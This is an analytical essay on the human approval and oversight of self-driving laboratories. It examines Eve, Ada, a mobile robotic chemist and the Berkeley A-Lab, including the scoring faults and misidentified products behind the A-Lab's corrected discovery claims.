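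The learning campaign began with 4,800 compounds from a library of 14,400. The software then chose compounds from the remaining 9,600 in batches of 96, favouring those with high predicted activity or high uncertainty. Eve tested each chosen compound at six concentrations, with eight repeats of each. After three rounds, the campaign had covered 5,088 compounds, or about 35% of the library. The paper's section on the algorithm gives a batch size of 64, but the experiments used 96.

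This division of labour leaves out one decision. Before the three rounds, the team ran two trial rounds, used the results to compare ways of combining the detailed measurements with the cruder ones from the first screen, and picked the method that performed best. This could count as part of setting up the learning problem, but people made the choice after seeing experimental results, and it affected which compounds the software later selected. "Defined at the start" can therefore include a period when people were still adjusting the method.

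The three rounds showed that the loop worked, but the paper's claim that Eve saves money comes from replayed data. Eve had already screened all 14,400 compounds in the ordinary way. The authors hid those results from the software and revealed each one only when the software selected that compound. This let them simulate thousands of rounds without new experiments. They scored each simulation as follows:

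net benefit = cost saved on untested compounds − value of missed hits − cost of the learning rounds

A hit is a compound that passes the test. In the paper's most detailed example, the cheapest option was to screen between a third and a half of the library and accept that some hits would be missed. Selective screening paid off under most of the cost conditions tried, and did best when compounds were valuable and tests were fast.

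These results support the software's method of choosing compounds, but they give little evidence of how fast the whole system was. The replay compared the method with screening the library in a random order. The paper acknowledges that an order based on chemical diversity should find hits sooner than a random one, but it did not test this. The replay also used a range of assumed costs for a learning round, so it did not measure how long Eve waited for people to start the programs.

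Eve's best-known finding is that TNP-470, a compound previously investigated as a cancer drug, blocks an enzyme of the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax*. Eve found this by testing every compound in a separate library of about 1,600 approved drugs and retesting the hits, rather than using the learning loop, because the researchers considered that library too small for selective screening. They confirmed the finding with a separate enzyme test, in which the parasite's enzyme was about 1,000 times as sensitive to TNP-470 as the human one. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* describes Eve's use of machine learning and the TNP-470 result in the same sentence, so a reader could easily think that one produced the other.

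### Eve with language models in 2026

By 2026 Eve was at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, where King's group had added language models and returned to basic research on yeast. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower, Naval and colleagues, 2026, *Journal of the Royal Society Interface*) describes language-model agents connected to automated equipment that grows yeast and measures the small molecules in it.

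The researchers note that language models often struggle with logical structures, so they guide the agents with a structured vocabulary, experimental constraints and a method that learns logical relationships from data. They report that this makes the automated work more coherent and reliable.

In the orphan-enzyme study, every hypothesis was that a particular gene encoded a particular enzyme, so anyone who knew the strains and metabolites in stock could list every experiment that might follow. Language models can propose many more kinds of hypothesis, so people also have to approve the vocabulary and constraints, which must provide much of the control that a short list of materials provided for Adam. It is harder to foresee everything these rules will allow than to read a list.

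The university's announcement is less precise than the older papers about who did what. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) quotes one of the researchers as saying that the system could identify promising questions, recommend experiments and evaluate their outcomes. By this account, the software generated the hypotheses. Its recommendations may still have needed a person's approval, and the announcement does not say whether anyone chose which hypotheses to test in the laboratory. It also does not say who loaded the equipment, who moved samples between the instruments, or how many hypotheses the experiments supported.

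The announcement's entry should be "not reported" for both the approval of experiments and the physical handling. King says in the announcement that people remain essential for setting research priorities, interpreting the wider significance of results and ensuring ethical oversight. But he is talking about such systems in general, so his statement does not establish who made these decisions in the yeast study.

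### The case for approving only the question

Adam's circumstances were close to ideal for a single approval at the start. Soldatova and Rzhetsky (2011) explain in *Representation of research hypotheses* that the robot worked in a "closed world" with a finite number of reactions, metabolites and yeast strains. By approving the contents of the freezer and the list of metabolites, a person set a firm limit on what could happen. The experiments were also alike and low-risk, since they consisted of growing yeast in small wells inside an enclosure.

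Approving experiments one at a time would have been impractical, because at 1,000 experiments a day, spending one minute on each would take a person nearly 17 hours. Reviewing them in batches would be more realistic, though a one-day review would still lengthen a four-day experiment by a quarter. Sparkes and colleagues argue that software handles data more consistently than people do and can keep a full record of its reasoning. If that record is good, people can do much of their checking afterwards.

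Closed-world software treats anything missing from its model as false, so no growth curve, however odd, could have led Adam's software to a hypothesis involving a kinase. This gap was much more dangerous than the nutrients missing from the 2004 robot's stock. The missing nutrients left answers unresolved, which revealed the problem, whereas the result for YIL033C looked like a success.

Sparkes and colleagues reply that human scientists depend on the same imperfect databases, and that experiments will usually refute a hypothesis based on a false entry. This is a good answer for false entries, but it works less well for missing information, because the results may then support the wrong hypothesis, as they did here. Sparkes and colleagues also expect better models and broader background knowledge to eventually close the gap between robots and people. A broader model would have included the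 kinases, but somebody would still have to judge what it lacked.

Eve's tests had a similar limit. They could show that a compound did not harm yeast carrying the human version of one enzyme, but not that it was safe for the rest of the human body. The paper says so and calls for further studies. More rounds would not have revealed harm elsewhere in the body, because the test people approved at the start could not detect it.

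If scientists approve only the question and the materials, they have to catch everything they overlooked in the final analysis. Adam's team could do this because it had only 20 conclusions to look up, and even then it ran direct protein tests for just one of the 13 enzymes. A faster system with a wider choice of questions would give its scientists many more conclusions to check, and those that most need checking might have some of the best statistics, as YIL033C did.

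## Approving a range of settings in advance: Ada and the mobile robotic chemist

In many materials laboratories, the software chooses settings instead of hypotheses. People pick the variables, set a range for each and name the quantity to improve, and the software picks every experiment inside those ranges without further approval. The campaign ends with a recipe that scored well, so there is no biological claim like Adam's to check against the literature. But before the first sample, people have to choose ranges that contain a good recipe and a score that rises only when the material improves.

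### Ada's first campaign

Ada is a self-driving laboratory at the University of British Columbia that makes and tests thin films. *Self-driving laboratory for accelerated discovery of thin-film materials* (MacLeod, Parlane and colleagues, 2019) describes its first campaign, which used spiro-OMeTAD, an organic material that carries positive charges, called holes, in some solar cells. The goal was to maximize hole mobility, which is how easily the holes move through the film. The researchers let the software vary the amount of a cobalt compound (the dopant) and the heating time, and fixed everything else themselves.

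| Setting | Who chose it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Dopant molecules per molecule of spiro-OMeTAD | Software, for each film | 0 to 1 |
| Heating time | Software, for each film | 0 to 238 seconds in the films made |
| Plasticiser | People, once | 0.2 of the combined mass of the other two ingredients |
| Solvent | People, once | Equal volumes of acetonitrile and toluene |
| Spin coating | People, once | 1,000 revolutions per minute for 60 seconds |
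| Hot-air furnace | People, once | Heats the slide to 165 °C over about 100 seconds |

The paper gives no upper limit for the heating time, so the table shows the longest time in the results.

For each film, a robot arm mixed the stock solutions, dispensed the mixture onto a spinning glass slide, held the slide in the hot air and cooled it over a fan. It then photographed the film, measured how much light the film reflected and transmitted, and pressed a probe onto it to measure its electrical conductance. Each film took about 20 minutes.

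Hole mobility itself is slow to measure because it normally requires a device with several layers. The team used a faster substitute, which they call pseudomobility:

pseudomobility = conductance ÷ light absorbed by the charged molecules

Conductance depends on how many holes the film contains and on how easily they move, which is their mobility. The absorbed light indicates the number of holes, so dividing conductance by it gives a figure proportional to mobility. The software calculated this figure at seven positions on each film and used the average as the film's score.

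Nobody approved individual films, although the control software allowed it. *ChemOS* (Roch, Häse and colleagues, 2020) describes the program that managed the search as able to run unsupervised or to take researchers' feedback during a run, and it can exchange messages with them by email or Slack. MacLeod and colleagues report no such feedback during their runs. Updating the model took about a minute per film, and to avoid even that wait, the program worked out each recipe before it had the result of the film just finished. Waiting for a person to approve each film would have been a long delay for a team trying to save one minute in every twenty.

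People still prepared the stock solutions, cleaned the slides by hand and restocked the robot every seven films, so Ada could run unattended for only about 2 hours and 20 minutes at a time. MacLeod's 2022 thesis on the project, *A self-driving laboratory for optimizing thin-film materials*, says the campaign ran "without ongoing human intervention", which is true of the decisions but not of the manual steps.

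The team ran the campaign twice, making 35 films each time. Each run took under 30 hours, including restocking. At 20 minutes a film, 35 films take Ada less than 12 hours. The paper doesn't report how much of the remaining time Ada spent waiting for supplies.

The authors report that both runs converged on a dopant ratio of about 0.4 and a heating time of about 75 seconds. Their data suggest a range of similarly good recipes rather than a single best one. In the second run, the highest score, 748, came from a film with a ratio of 0.247 and 59 seconds of heating, and several other films with ratios up to about 0.46 scored above 700. Ten copies of the top-scoring film averaged 656. Anyone approving a final recipe would benefit from copies like these, because the highest of 35 scores is likely to be partly luck.

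### Choosing a compromise after the results

Ada's next campaign had two conflicting goals, to make palladium films more conductive and to make them at lower temperatures. MacLeod, Parlane and colleagues (2022), in *A self-driving laboratory advances the Pareto front for material properties*, made the films by combustion synthesis, in which a palladium salt and a fuel react when heated and leave metal behind. Higher temperatures usually give a more conductive film, but many plastics cannot survive them. How much conductivity to give up for a cooler process depends on the material to be coated.

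Suppose a laboratory has made three films, with conductivity in arbitrary units:

| Film | Heating temperature | Conductivity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 190 °C | 1 |
| B | 230 °C | 5 |
| C | 240 °C | 4 |

Film C needs more heat than B and conducts less well, so nobody would choose it. A needs less heat than B, but B conducts better, so neither beats the other. A and B form the Pareto front, the set of results that nobody can improve on one goal without losing something on the other.

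A simpler search would combine the goals into one score before it started, for example by subtracting a penalty for each degree of heating. Film B needs 40 degrees more than film A, and its conductivity is 4 units higher. A penalty of 0.05 units per degree subtracts 2 units for the extra heat, so B scores higher. A penalty of 0.2 subtracts 8, so A scores higher. Whoever sets the penalty therefore in effect chooses between A and B before seeing either film.

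Ada's software searched for the whole front instead. It picked the experiment with the largest expected gain in the area under the front. In the example, if the area is measured from 280 °C and zero conductivity, film A covers a rectangle of 90 × 1 and film B one of 50 × 5. Together they cover 290, counting their overlap once. Film C adds nothing because its rectangle lies inside B's. A new film with a conductivity of 3 at 210 °C would raise the total to 330, so a recipe likely to produce such a film would be worth trying. The real software worked with uncertain predictions, so it averaged the gain over the range of results its model predicted.

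This method still needs some value judgements in advance. The researchers set 280 °C as the highest temperature of interest and 5% of the best conductivity found so far as the lowest conductivity of interest. A film with lower conductivity would have added nothing to the area, however little heat it needed. Anyone who wanted very poor conductors would have had to lower that minimum before the search.

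The researchers also set the range of recipes the software could choose from. It could vary the blend of two fuels, the ratio of fuel to oxidiser, the concentration of the solution and the heating temperature, from 180 to 280 °C. The researchers had already found that both fuels, glycine and acetylacetone, gave conductive films below 300 °C. They picked the first eight recipes by hand to cover most of the range, and the software then chose more than fifty. They ran this campaign four times, for 253 experiments in total.

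Ada made about two samples an hour and could run 40 to 60 experiments before it needed new supplies, so it could work unattended for 20 to 30 hours, around ten times as long as in the first campaign. It ran longer because it could process more samples between refills, while the level of approval stayed the same.

After the search, the researchers chose three recipes from the front, at 191, 200 and 226 °C, and made three films from each on a separate spray coater. They used spray coating because Ada's method, drying single drops in wells 18 millimetres wide, left uneven films, and they wanted a method that could cover larger areas. They set up the hotplate and fixed the slides to it themselves, then measured the films with Ada's probe. The 226 °C recipe gave a conductivity of 2.0 million siemens per metre, at the bottom of the range reported for palladium films made by sputtering, a vacuum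 process. The 191 °C recipe gave about a twentieth of that, but at a temperature that some plastics can withstand. The researchers made all nine films on glass, so they did not test the process on those plastics.

If the researchers had committed to a single weighting, the search could have concentrated on one end of the front and left them with little choice at the other. They approved the compromise after the search instead, so some experiments went to films that nobody would use, but they could first see what they would give up for each degree of cooling.

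### The mobile robotic chemist

In *A mobile robotic chemist*, Burger, Maffettone and colleagues (2020) used a robot that moves between ordinary laboratory instruments to search for mixtures that produce hydrogen from water under light. The catalyst was a polymer called P10. The mixture also needed a hole scavenger, which uses up the positive charges that light creates in the catalyst.

The team narrowed the ingredients with a separate screen before the main search. They chose scavengers from biological sources, and the robot tested each one with P10 at 50 grams per litre, or at the highest concentration that would dissolve. If a sample produced more than a set amount of hydrogen, the robot automatically tested it five more times. Most scavengers produced little or no hydrogen, and the team took the amino acid L-cysteine into the main search. The other ingredients in that search included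 sodium hydroxide, sodium disilicate, three dyes, a detergent and a water-soluble polymer.

The main search had ten variables. Burger and colleagues report that the robot performed 688 experiments in eight days and found mixtures six times as active as the ones it started with. The robot worked in batches of 16, including two controls with a fixed recipe. Since 688 is exactly 43 batches, the total probably includes the controls, so the software would have chosen about 600 mixtures. The robot could prepare one batch while a second was under the lamps and a third was in the analyser, so the software sometimes had to choose a batch before it had the results of earlier ones.

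People loaded the vials, liquids and solids. The system sent them a text message when supplies ran low or it had no more room for finished samples. Its storage held 39 racks of 16 vials, or 624 vials, so somebody almost certainly had to restock during the campaign. Eight cameras covered the laboratory around the clock, and when something went wrong, an operator could often check the footage and restart the work remotely.

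The team also kept a detailed log of errors while developing the system, which is rare in this literature. Over 50 days in April and May 2019, the robot spent 32.6% of its time working and 4.5% in error. By July the team had cut errors to about one per 200 samples. At that rate, a 688-sample campaign would have three or four errors. The log records faults but not human actions, so it doesn't show how long the robot ran before somebody had to step in.

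The authors estimate that a person could do two of these experiments a day. The campaign's 688 would therefore take 344 working days. For 1,000 experiments, they compare three ways of working:

| Method | Researcher's time | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 500 days | 700 days, with weekends |
| Semi-automated, 100 samples per batch | 5 days | 12 days |
| Mobile robot | Half a day | About 12 days at the campaign's pace |

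The last total is calculated from the campaign's rate of 86 experiments a day, and the other figures are the authors'. They conclude that the robot is 500 to 1,000 times faster than manual work and at least 10 times faster than the semi-automated method. These ratios compare the researcher's time each method takes. In calendar time, the robot was about 60 times as fast as a person and hardly faster than the semi-automated method, in which a researcher set up every batch. The half-day covers only the set-up, not restocking or restarting the system after a fault.

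The authors answer part of this well. A batch of 100 is too large for efficient Bayesian optimisation, and smaller batches would slow the semi-automated method because a researcher would have to load and unload it more often. The researcher would also have to collect each batch's results and decide what to run next. The robot's advantage was therefore that it could run small batches without adding work for a researcher, which let the software learn more often. However, the table compares only the time for a fixed number of experiments. A direct comparison would have measured how long each method took to find an equally good mixture.

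The search may also not have needed all 688 experiments. After the campaign, Burger and colleagues fitted a model to the results and ran the search on that model 100 times from different starting points. On average, it took 161 experiments to find a mixture with 95% of the highest hydrogen production. The real campaign ran its first 161 experiments in about two days. Someone who reviewed the results each evening might have stopped early, but they would not have known how close they were to the maximum, because the team could only estimate it once it had all the data.

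### What a fixed space rules out

Software can choose only among the ingredients that people have included, though it can leave some of them out. The best mixture in the robot's search contained P10, L-cysteine, sodium hydroxide and sodium disilicate, but none of the dyes, the detergent or the extra polymer. If the team included these hoping they would help, the mistake only used up some experiments.

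Omissions are harder to notice. In tests by Burger and colleagues, P10 produced hydrogen about three times as fast with triethanolamine, a common scavenger made from petrochemicals, as with L-cysteine. The team wanted a scavenger from a biological source, so the main search did not include triethanolamine. The "best mixture" therefore means the best mixture with L-cysteine. The campaign did not establish whether the other ingredients would have improved a mixture with triethanolamine as much.

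A fixed setting can also prevent the software from separating two causes. Ada's furnace took about 100 seconds to heat a slide to 165 °C, so a film removed after 75 seconds never reached that temperature. Up to 100 seconds, films heated for longer also got hotter. It is therefore unclear from the campaign whether 75 seconds was the best time or whether the film needed to stay below a certain temperature. A chemist who suspected the second explanation would want to try a cooler furnace for several minutes, but the search space didn't include that option.

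These problems are a reason to approve wide ranges, and Ada's first campaign shows what a wide range can reveal. The software searched higher dopant levels and longer heating times than researchers usually try with these materials. It found a second, lower peak that the researchers had not expected, where films with a lot of dopant and more than 200 seconds of heating performed better than films with a medium amount of dopant and similar heating. In the robot's photographs, the researchers saw that the medium-dopant films had pulled back from the glass into patches, while the high-dopant films had mostly stayed intact. A cautious person approving each experiment might have rejected the high-dopant, long-heating recipes as a waste of material.

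However, a larger space is harder to search. With ten allowed values per variable, two variables give 100 combinations, four give 10,000 and ten give 10 billion. Bayesian optimisation only has to test a tiny fraction of them, but each additional variable still makes it more likely that the search misses a good region. Whoever approves the space therefore has to decide what can be left out.

### When the measure of success is wrong

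A loop optimises a bad measure as readily as a good one, so evidence that something is wrong usually has to come from outside the loop.

Before relying on pseudomobility, MacLeod and colleagues compared Ada's figures with hole mobility measured directly in solar-cell-style test devices. They made the devices by hand at six dopant ratios, but left one ratio out of the comparison because they had no reliable thickness for it. The two measures followed a similar pattern. But the comparison varied only the dopant, while the campaign also varied the heating time, so it gives less reason to trust pseudomobility for films that differ mainly in heating time.

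Burger and colleagues similarly checked whether their result depended on the robot's lamps. They made the best mixture and a control by hand and tested both under a solar simulator, which imitates sunlight more closely than the lamps do. The best mixture produced 5.6 times as much hydrogen as the control, compared with 6.3 times in the robot's search. The improvement would probably have shrunk much more if the mixture had worked well only under the lamps.

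The averaging rule can change which recipes score well. In Ada's first campaign, the score was the average of all seven positions, so bare patches lowered it. One film with a ratio of 0.387 and 81 seconds of heating scored 281, with very large variation between positions, while an almost identical recipe gave an even film that scored 734. In the palladium campaign, the software discarded every position with zero conductance before averaging, so a film with large gaps could score as well as a complete one. The researchers did this because dried drops are uneven and they wanted to know how well the metal itself conducted. But the score no longer measured whether a recipe made a usable coating. Evidence of that came later from the spray-coated films, whose thickness varied by less than 5% across the central area and whose conductivity varied by less than 18%.

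A measurement fault can produce a falsely high score. During the first run of Ada's first campaign, a brief power failure disturbed the light measurement for one film. The absorption reading was far too low, and because pseudomobility is calculated by dividing by that reading, the film scored 2,600. No valid film in either run scored above 750. The researchers removed the result from their analysis, but Ada sent each score to the planning software automatically, so the false one probably influenced later choices. It did little harm because the film's recipe happened to be close to the best region. If the same fault had affected a film with a poor recipe, the software might have used many of the remaining experiments on similar recipes.

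A person approving each film would have noticed a score more than three times as high as any other, but a simple rule that paused the search whenever a result fell outside a plausible range would also have flagged it. With that rule, scientists could still approve a range of settings in advance and would only need to make a decision when the search paused.

Roch and colleagues give an example of a score that omits something people may care about. They asked the software to match a shade of green using five coloured solutions, one of which was already green. It found a match using four of them (43.6% green, 30.0% blue, 19.6% yellow and 6.8% orange). The score didn't penalise extra ingredients. This doesn't matter for coloured water, but a manufacturer would have to buy, store and test each extra ingredient.

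### Did anyone change the space midway?

None of these teams reports changing the variables or ranges during a campaign, so under the earlier procedure the entry is "not reported" rather than "no". There is good reason to think that Ada's teams kept them fixed. They repeated the first campaign twice and the palladium campaign four times to check that the results agreed, and changing the variables or ranges partway through would have spoiled the comparison.

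The changes came between campaigns. The researchers transferred the palladium recipes to the spray coater by hand, then let the software control the spraying. *A self-driving laboratory optimizes a scalable materials manufacturing process* reports that this search reached a conductivity of 4.08 million siemens per metre, double the previous best for the process. The earlier search could not have found these films because its variables did not include any spray settings. People had to see the limits of the dried drops, decide that the coating method mattered and rebuild the equipment.

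Members of the group that built Ada reviewed the field in *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* (Brown, Soni and colleagues, 2026). They argue that choosing a suitable problem is probably the hardest part of designing a self-driving laboratory, and they advise others to expect their goals to change and to build equipment from parts they can swap. They also recommend fast substitute measurements like pseudomobility, which they say few laboratories use.

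The same group has since gone back to a preset compromise for at least one problem. Brown and colleagues describe a version of Ada that tunes reactors for converting carbon dioxide. It searched six variables in fewer than 40 experiments, and its score was the share of carbon dioxide used multiplied by the rate at which the reactor made the product. Using 20% of the gas at a rate of 30 therefore scores the same as using 60% at a rate of 10, although an operator who pays a lot for carbon dioxide would prefer the second. A single score is easier to optimise with few experiments, but the people who approve it have to know their preferences in advance.

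Current campaigns still follow this pattern. *A Modular Approach to Studying Polymer Processing Using a Self-Driving Lab* (Snapp, Palomba and Brown, 2026) describes a system at Boston University that sprays thin films of a cellulose-based polymer and searches for the most iridescent one, whose colour changes most with the viewing angle. The team rebuilt an airbrush so that software could separately control its needle position, its air valve opening and the length of each spray. A robot arm moves the samples, and a camera captures four viewing angles in one image. The people who designed the airbrush and camera station decided which spray settings the software could explore and which angles the camera could capture.

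Such equipment is also becoming cheaper. The University of Chicago's *Fully automated lab system learns to grow materials on its own* describes a self-driving system for making thin films that a team of undergraduates built from scratch for less than $100,000. If more laboratories can afford to build their own, more of them will have to choose variables, ranges and scores for the first time. It could be useful for them to run a short trial campaign before approving those choices. A dozen samples spread across the space would show whether the best results lie at the edge of a range, and whether the highest-scoring samples are ones a specialist would want, before most of the budget is spent.

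## Approving a list of targets and checking the products later: the Berkeley A-Lab

At the A-Lab in Berkeley, people approved a list of inorganic powders to make, whereas Ada's researchers had approved a range of settings and a score. The A-Lab's software then had to work out how to make each powder, and it also assessed whether the robots had succeeded. People mainly checked those assessments after the experiments were over.

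Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 new compounds in 17 days. The corrected paper, retitled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reports 353 experiments and 36 of 57 compounds made, with four more inconclusive.

### How people settled the list

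The team searched the Materials Project, a public database of known and predicted materials, for compounds that calculations predicted to be stable or very nearly so but that were missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a standard catalogue of known crystals. A compound is stable if it cannot lower its energy by splitting into other compounds. The team excluded compounds that had fewer than three elements, contained radioactive, toxic or very rare elements, or belonged to types that are awkward to handle, such as sulfides. They also removed every composition that appeared in two collections of published results, which left 432 candidates.

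Software then calculated that 146 of these would survive in air at 600 to 1,100 °C. From those, the researchers manually picked the targets whose starting powders were easy to get. Most exclusions came from the calculations, but people set the thresholds. The final selection served as approval for the whole campaign, since the authors report no later approval of any recipe.

### From recipe to powder

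For each target, a model trained on 33,343 published procedures proposed up to five sets of starting powders. The first set used the most common source of each element, and the others were based on recipes for similar materials. For one magnesium nickel phosphate, the most similar useful material scored 0.90 out of 1 for similarity. The fifth recipe was based on an yttrium molybdenum oxide that scored only 0.43.

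A second model predicted a temperature for each recipe. The researchers had decided to use the average of these predictions for each target, so that all five recipes could share a furnace. This saved furnace time, but some recipes ran at a different temperature from the one the model had predicted for them.

Robots weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol and ceramic balls, dried the mixture in a crucible and loaded up to eight crucibles into each of four furnaces. The furnaces held the samples at the chosen temperature for four hours. Once the samples had cooled, the robots ground each product, spread it on a holder and put it in an X-ray instrument for eight minutes.

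### How the software read the X-ray patterns

The atoms in a crystal form a repeating arrangement, which scatters X-rays strongly at some angles and barely at others. The angles depend on the distances between layers of atoms, and the strength at each angle depends on which atoms sit where. A plot of strength against angle shows a pattern of peaks that can be used to identify the compound. In a mixture, the patterns of all the compounds overlap.

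Refinement means fitting a calculated pattern to the measured one. The analyst proposes a crystal structure for each compound in the sample, calculates the pattern they should give together, and adjusts the crystal dimensions, the amounts and the peak widths until the two patterns match as closely as possible. The result includes the percentage of each compound. But refinement only tests proposed structures, so a good fit does not show whether another compound would explain the pattern equally well.

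The A-Lab used two programs for this. A neural network, trained separately for each target, compared the pattern with simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds containing the same elements. A second program then refined the fit. According to the supplement by Szymanski and colleagues, the team trained this second program on eight patterns, all from samples of one lithium manganese oxide, and tested it on three mixtures of two simple compounds. Together, the campaign's targets contained 33 elements and had 40 types of structure. The second program's reward in training depended on reducing the mismatch between the measured and simulated patterns, not on whether the proposed compound made chemical sense.

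### When active learning took over

If none of the first recipes gave a product that was more than half target material, an active-learning program took over. It repeated the failed recipes at lower temperatures to identify the intermediate compounds, then searched for starting powders that would avoid forming the unhelpful intermediates.

The best example is a calcium iron phosphate, CaFe2P2O9. Four recipes at 1,100 °C gave glassy samples with little of the target. At 800 °C, all four formed the same two intermediate compounds, which would release only 8 milli-electronvolts per atom by turning into the target. The program tried other starting powders and found a set that formed a different intermediate, which would release 77 milli-electronvolts per atom. At 1,000 °C, this route gave a product that was 75% target, so the program stopped.

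Active learning improved the yield of nine targets, six of which had not formed at all with the first recipes. The literature-based recipes produced the other 30 of the 36 successful targets.

All of this depended on the X-ray readings. If the software misidentified a sample as mostly target, it stopped working on that target. It also stored every reaction it inferred in a shared database, which it used to skip experiments on other targets, so one misreading could have affected several searches.

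### What people did during the 17 days

The methods and supplement describe what running the A-Lab requires, but they contain no log of the campaign.

| What people did | When | Kind of work | What the authors do not report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded powders, vials, mixing balls and crucibles | Before the start | Manual step | How long it took |
| Refilled or replaced powders | When necessary | Manual step | How often |
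| Cleaned the X-ray sample holders | When clean ones ran out | Manual step | How often |
| Cleared faults, usually by following a set procedure | When a task stopped | Repair | How many, and how long each lasted |
| Removed samples with broken crucibles and told the software | When one broke | Repair | Whether any broke in the 17 days |
| Analysed patterns that the software fitted badly | Not stated | Decision | Whether it happened during the campaign |

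The supplement gives a fault rate, which Sisson's account of night-time alerts did not. The rate averaged about 3.9% over 1.5 years and 2,455 samples, and most faults were mechanical, such as a robot arm failing to pick something up. The campaign would have had about 14 faults if the rate is per sample, or closer to 70 if it applies to each of the five tasks named in the supplement. A fault paused one task until a person came, while the other stations kept running. "Continuous operation" therefore fairly describes the laboratory as a whole, but it doesn't tell us how long the laboratory ran unattended.

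The last row of the table matters most for judging autonomy. The authors write that people analyzed the data manually when the automated refinement gave a poor fit, but they do not say whether this happened before the software chose its next recipe. They do say that their later re-analysis of the successes did not affect the A-Lab's decisions. The control software let people submit experiments while the laboratory was running, but the paper does not mention anyone doing so. The original list of author contributions credits people with building the hardware, algorithms and control software, but nobody with tending the laboratory or reading the patterns.

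### From 41 of 58 to 36 of 57

*Nature* published the correction on 19 January 2026. In this *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) made two changes to the count.

| Version of the count | Made | Inconclusive | Not made | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 41 | 0 | 17 | 58 |
| Without Zn2Cr3FeO8, which was in the training data by mistake | 40 | 0 | 17 | 57 |
| After people re-read the patterns | 36 | 4 | 17 | 57 |

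X-ray diffraction alone could not show whether the four inconclusive compounds had been made, because their patterns were too similar to those of other known compounds. The success rate fell from 71% to 63%, and the share of recipes that produced their target fell from 37% to 30%.

People made two more of the compounds afterwards. The team thought that 11 of the 17 failures had reacted too slowly, so they retried six at higher temperatures, and ground the products of the other five by hand and reheated them. Each group yielded one target, Y3Ga3In2O12 at 1,100 °C instead of 1,000 °C and Mg3NiO4 after regrinding. The main text attributes both to regrinding, but the supplement attributes only Mg3NiO4 to it. These two raise the total to 38 of 57, or 67%, but they remain failures in the A-Lab's own score.

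The authors also give a figure of 70% (38 of 54), which leaves out three failed targets whose predicted stability they now doubt. That figure estimates how the campaign might have gone with better predictions, so 63% is the better one for comparing laboratories.

### The case against the original claims

The main criticism came from Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), chemists at Princeton University and University College London. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, they examined all 43 claimed compounds, the original 41 plus the two that people had finished. They concluded that none was new and that only three had been correctly identified.

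They found that 36 of the 43 counted as full successes and that each of the other seven targets made up less than half of its sample. (These are not the same 36 as in the corrected count.) Of the full successes, 35 had at least one of four problems, and many had several.

| Problem | Compounds affected, of 36 | Earliest check likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to support the claim | 18 | A person looks at the fitted curve |
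| The structure used in the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 | A person compares the structure with the target list |
| Nothing shows that the elements are arranged as predicted | 24 | Sometimes the pattern, sometimes only another instrument |
| The compound is correct but already known | 3 | A literature search before anyone approves the list |

The third problem is disorder. In each predicted compound, every element has its own positions in the crystal, but in real crystals two similar elements often share positions at random. The calculations behind the Materials Project cannot represent a position that is half magnesium and half nickel, so the database contains only ordered versions. For example, the target MgTi2NiO6 is an ordered version of a known mineral-like compound in which magnesium and nickel are mixed. Leeman and colleagues could fit the A-Lab's pattern with the known compound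 and a trace of nickel oxide. They estimate that two thirds of the successes were known disordered compounds of this kind.

They also argue that the difference matters in practice, because order can change how a material conducts electricity or responds to a magnetic field. Someone who chose a compound for a predicted property might make the disordered version and find that it lacks that property.

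Other mistakes were much easier to see. The A-Lab's fit to the pattern for Ba2ZrSnO6 left several clear peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues accounted for them with four known substances, two of which were leftover starting powders.

Their analysis has limits too. They lacked the raw data, so they reconstructed the patterns from the published graphs, and they do not present their own fits as definitive. They also did not produce an alternative fit for every compound. This does not much weaken their argument that the original evidence did not rule out known materials, because the burden of proof lay with the people claiming a discovery.

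They found significant problems with every compound except CaFe2P2O9, the calcium iron phosphate whose recipe the A-Lab had worked out by active learning. Researchers described it as a natural mineral in 2023, after the A-Lab team had submitted its paper.

### What the authors conceded

The A-Lab team conceded nearly all of the novelty claim. They wrote in the correction that they meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science", and that readers had misinterpreted the claim. This is hard to reconcile with the original paper, which said that the targets were new to the laboratory and, in the same sentence, that "52 of the 58 targets have no previous synthesis reports" to the authors' knowledge. Readers who took "novel" to mean new to science had therefore understood it correctly.

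The corrected supplement lists earlier reports of the same or closely related materials for 44 of the 57 targets, and the A-Lab failed to make 8 of these. Of the 13 targets for which the team found no earlier report, it failed to make 9, and Leeman and colleagues had disputed the evidence for the other 4. The numbers are small, and a related material isn't always the same material, but they suggest that the A-Lab succeeded more often when the target or something close to it had already been reported.

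The authors conceded much less about identification. They re-analysed the patterns by hand and maintain that, in each of the 36 remaining cases, they could get a satisfactory fit only by including the target. Reviewers assessed this re-analysis for *Nature*. But the authors count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, so their reply establishes less than it first appears to.

The A-Lab team counts its Mg3NiO4 sample as the target compound, while its critics count it as a known material. The predicted compound has magnesium and nickel in separate positions, which would produce an extra diffraction peak near 21 degrees, but the sample lacks that peak. Leeman and colleagues calculated from the size of the crystal that the sample did have three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom, but mixed at random, as in a series of compounds that chemists have studied for decades.

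Outside researchers have since adopted the stricter definition. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) count a prediction as successful only if the ordered structure forms and nobody has reported the compound before. They melted together the elements for 34 predicted compounds, mostly made of metals. Three met this standard, and ten formed disordered versions. Their method and materials differed from the A-Lab's, so the rates are not directly comparable, but the result makes it unlikely that the A-Lab's robots were the main cause of the disorder problem.

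### What an earlier human check could have caught

If a person had checked each apparent success before the software stopped work on it, they could have rejected the poor fits. For Ba2ZrSnO6, the unexplained peaks and leftover starting powders would have been a reason to keep trying. Active learning could then have continued while the powders and furnaces were still available.

Such a check need not have delayed the robots. Most targets did not depend on one another, so the A-Lab could have worked on others while one pattern waited for someone to read it. Reading only the apparent successes for 57 targets would also have been much less work than reading all 353 patterns.

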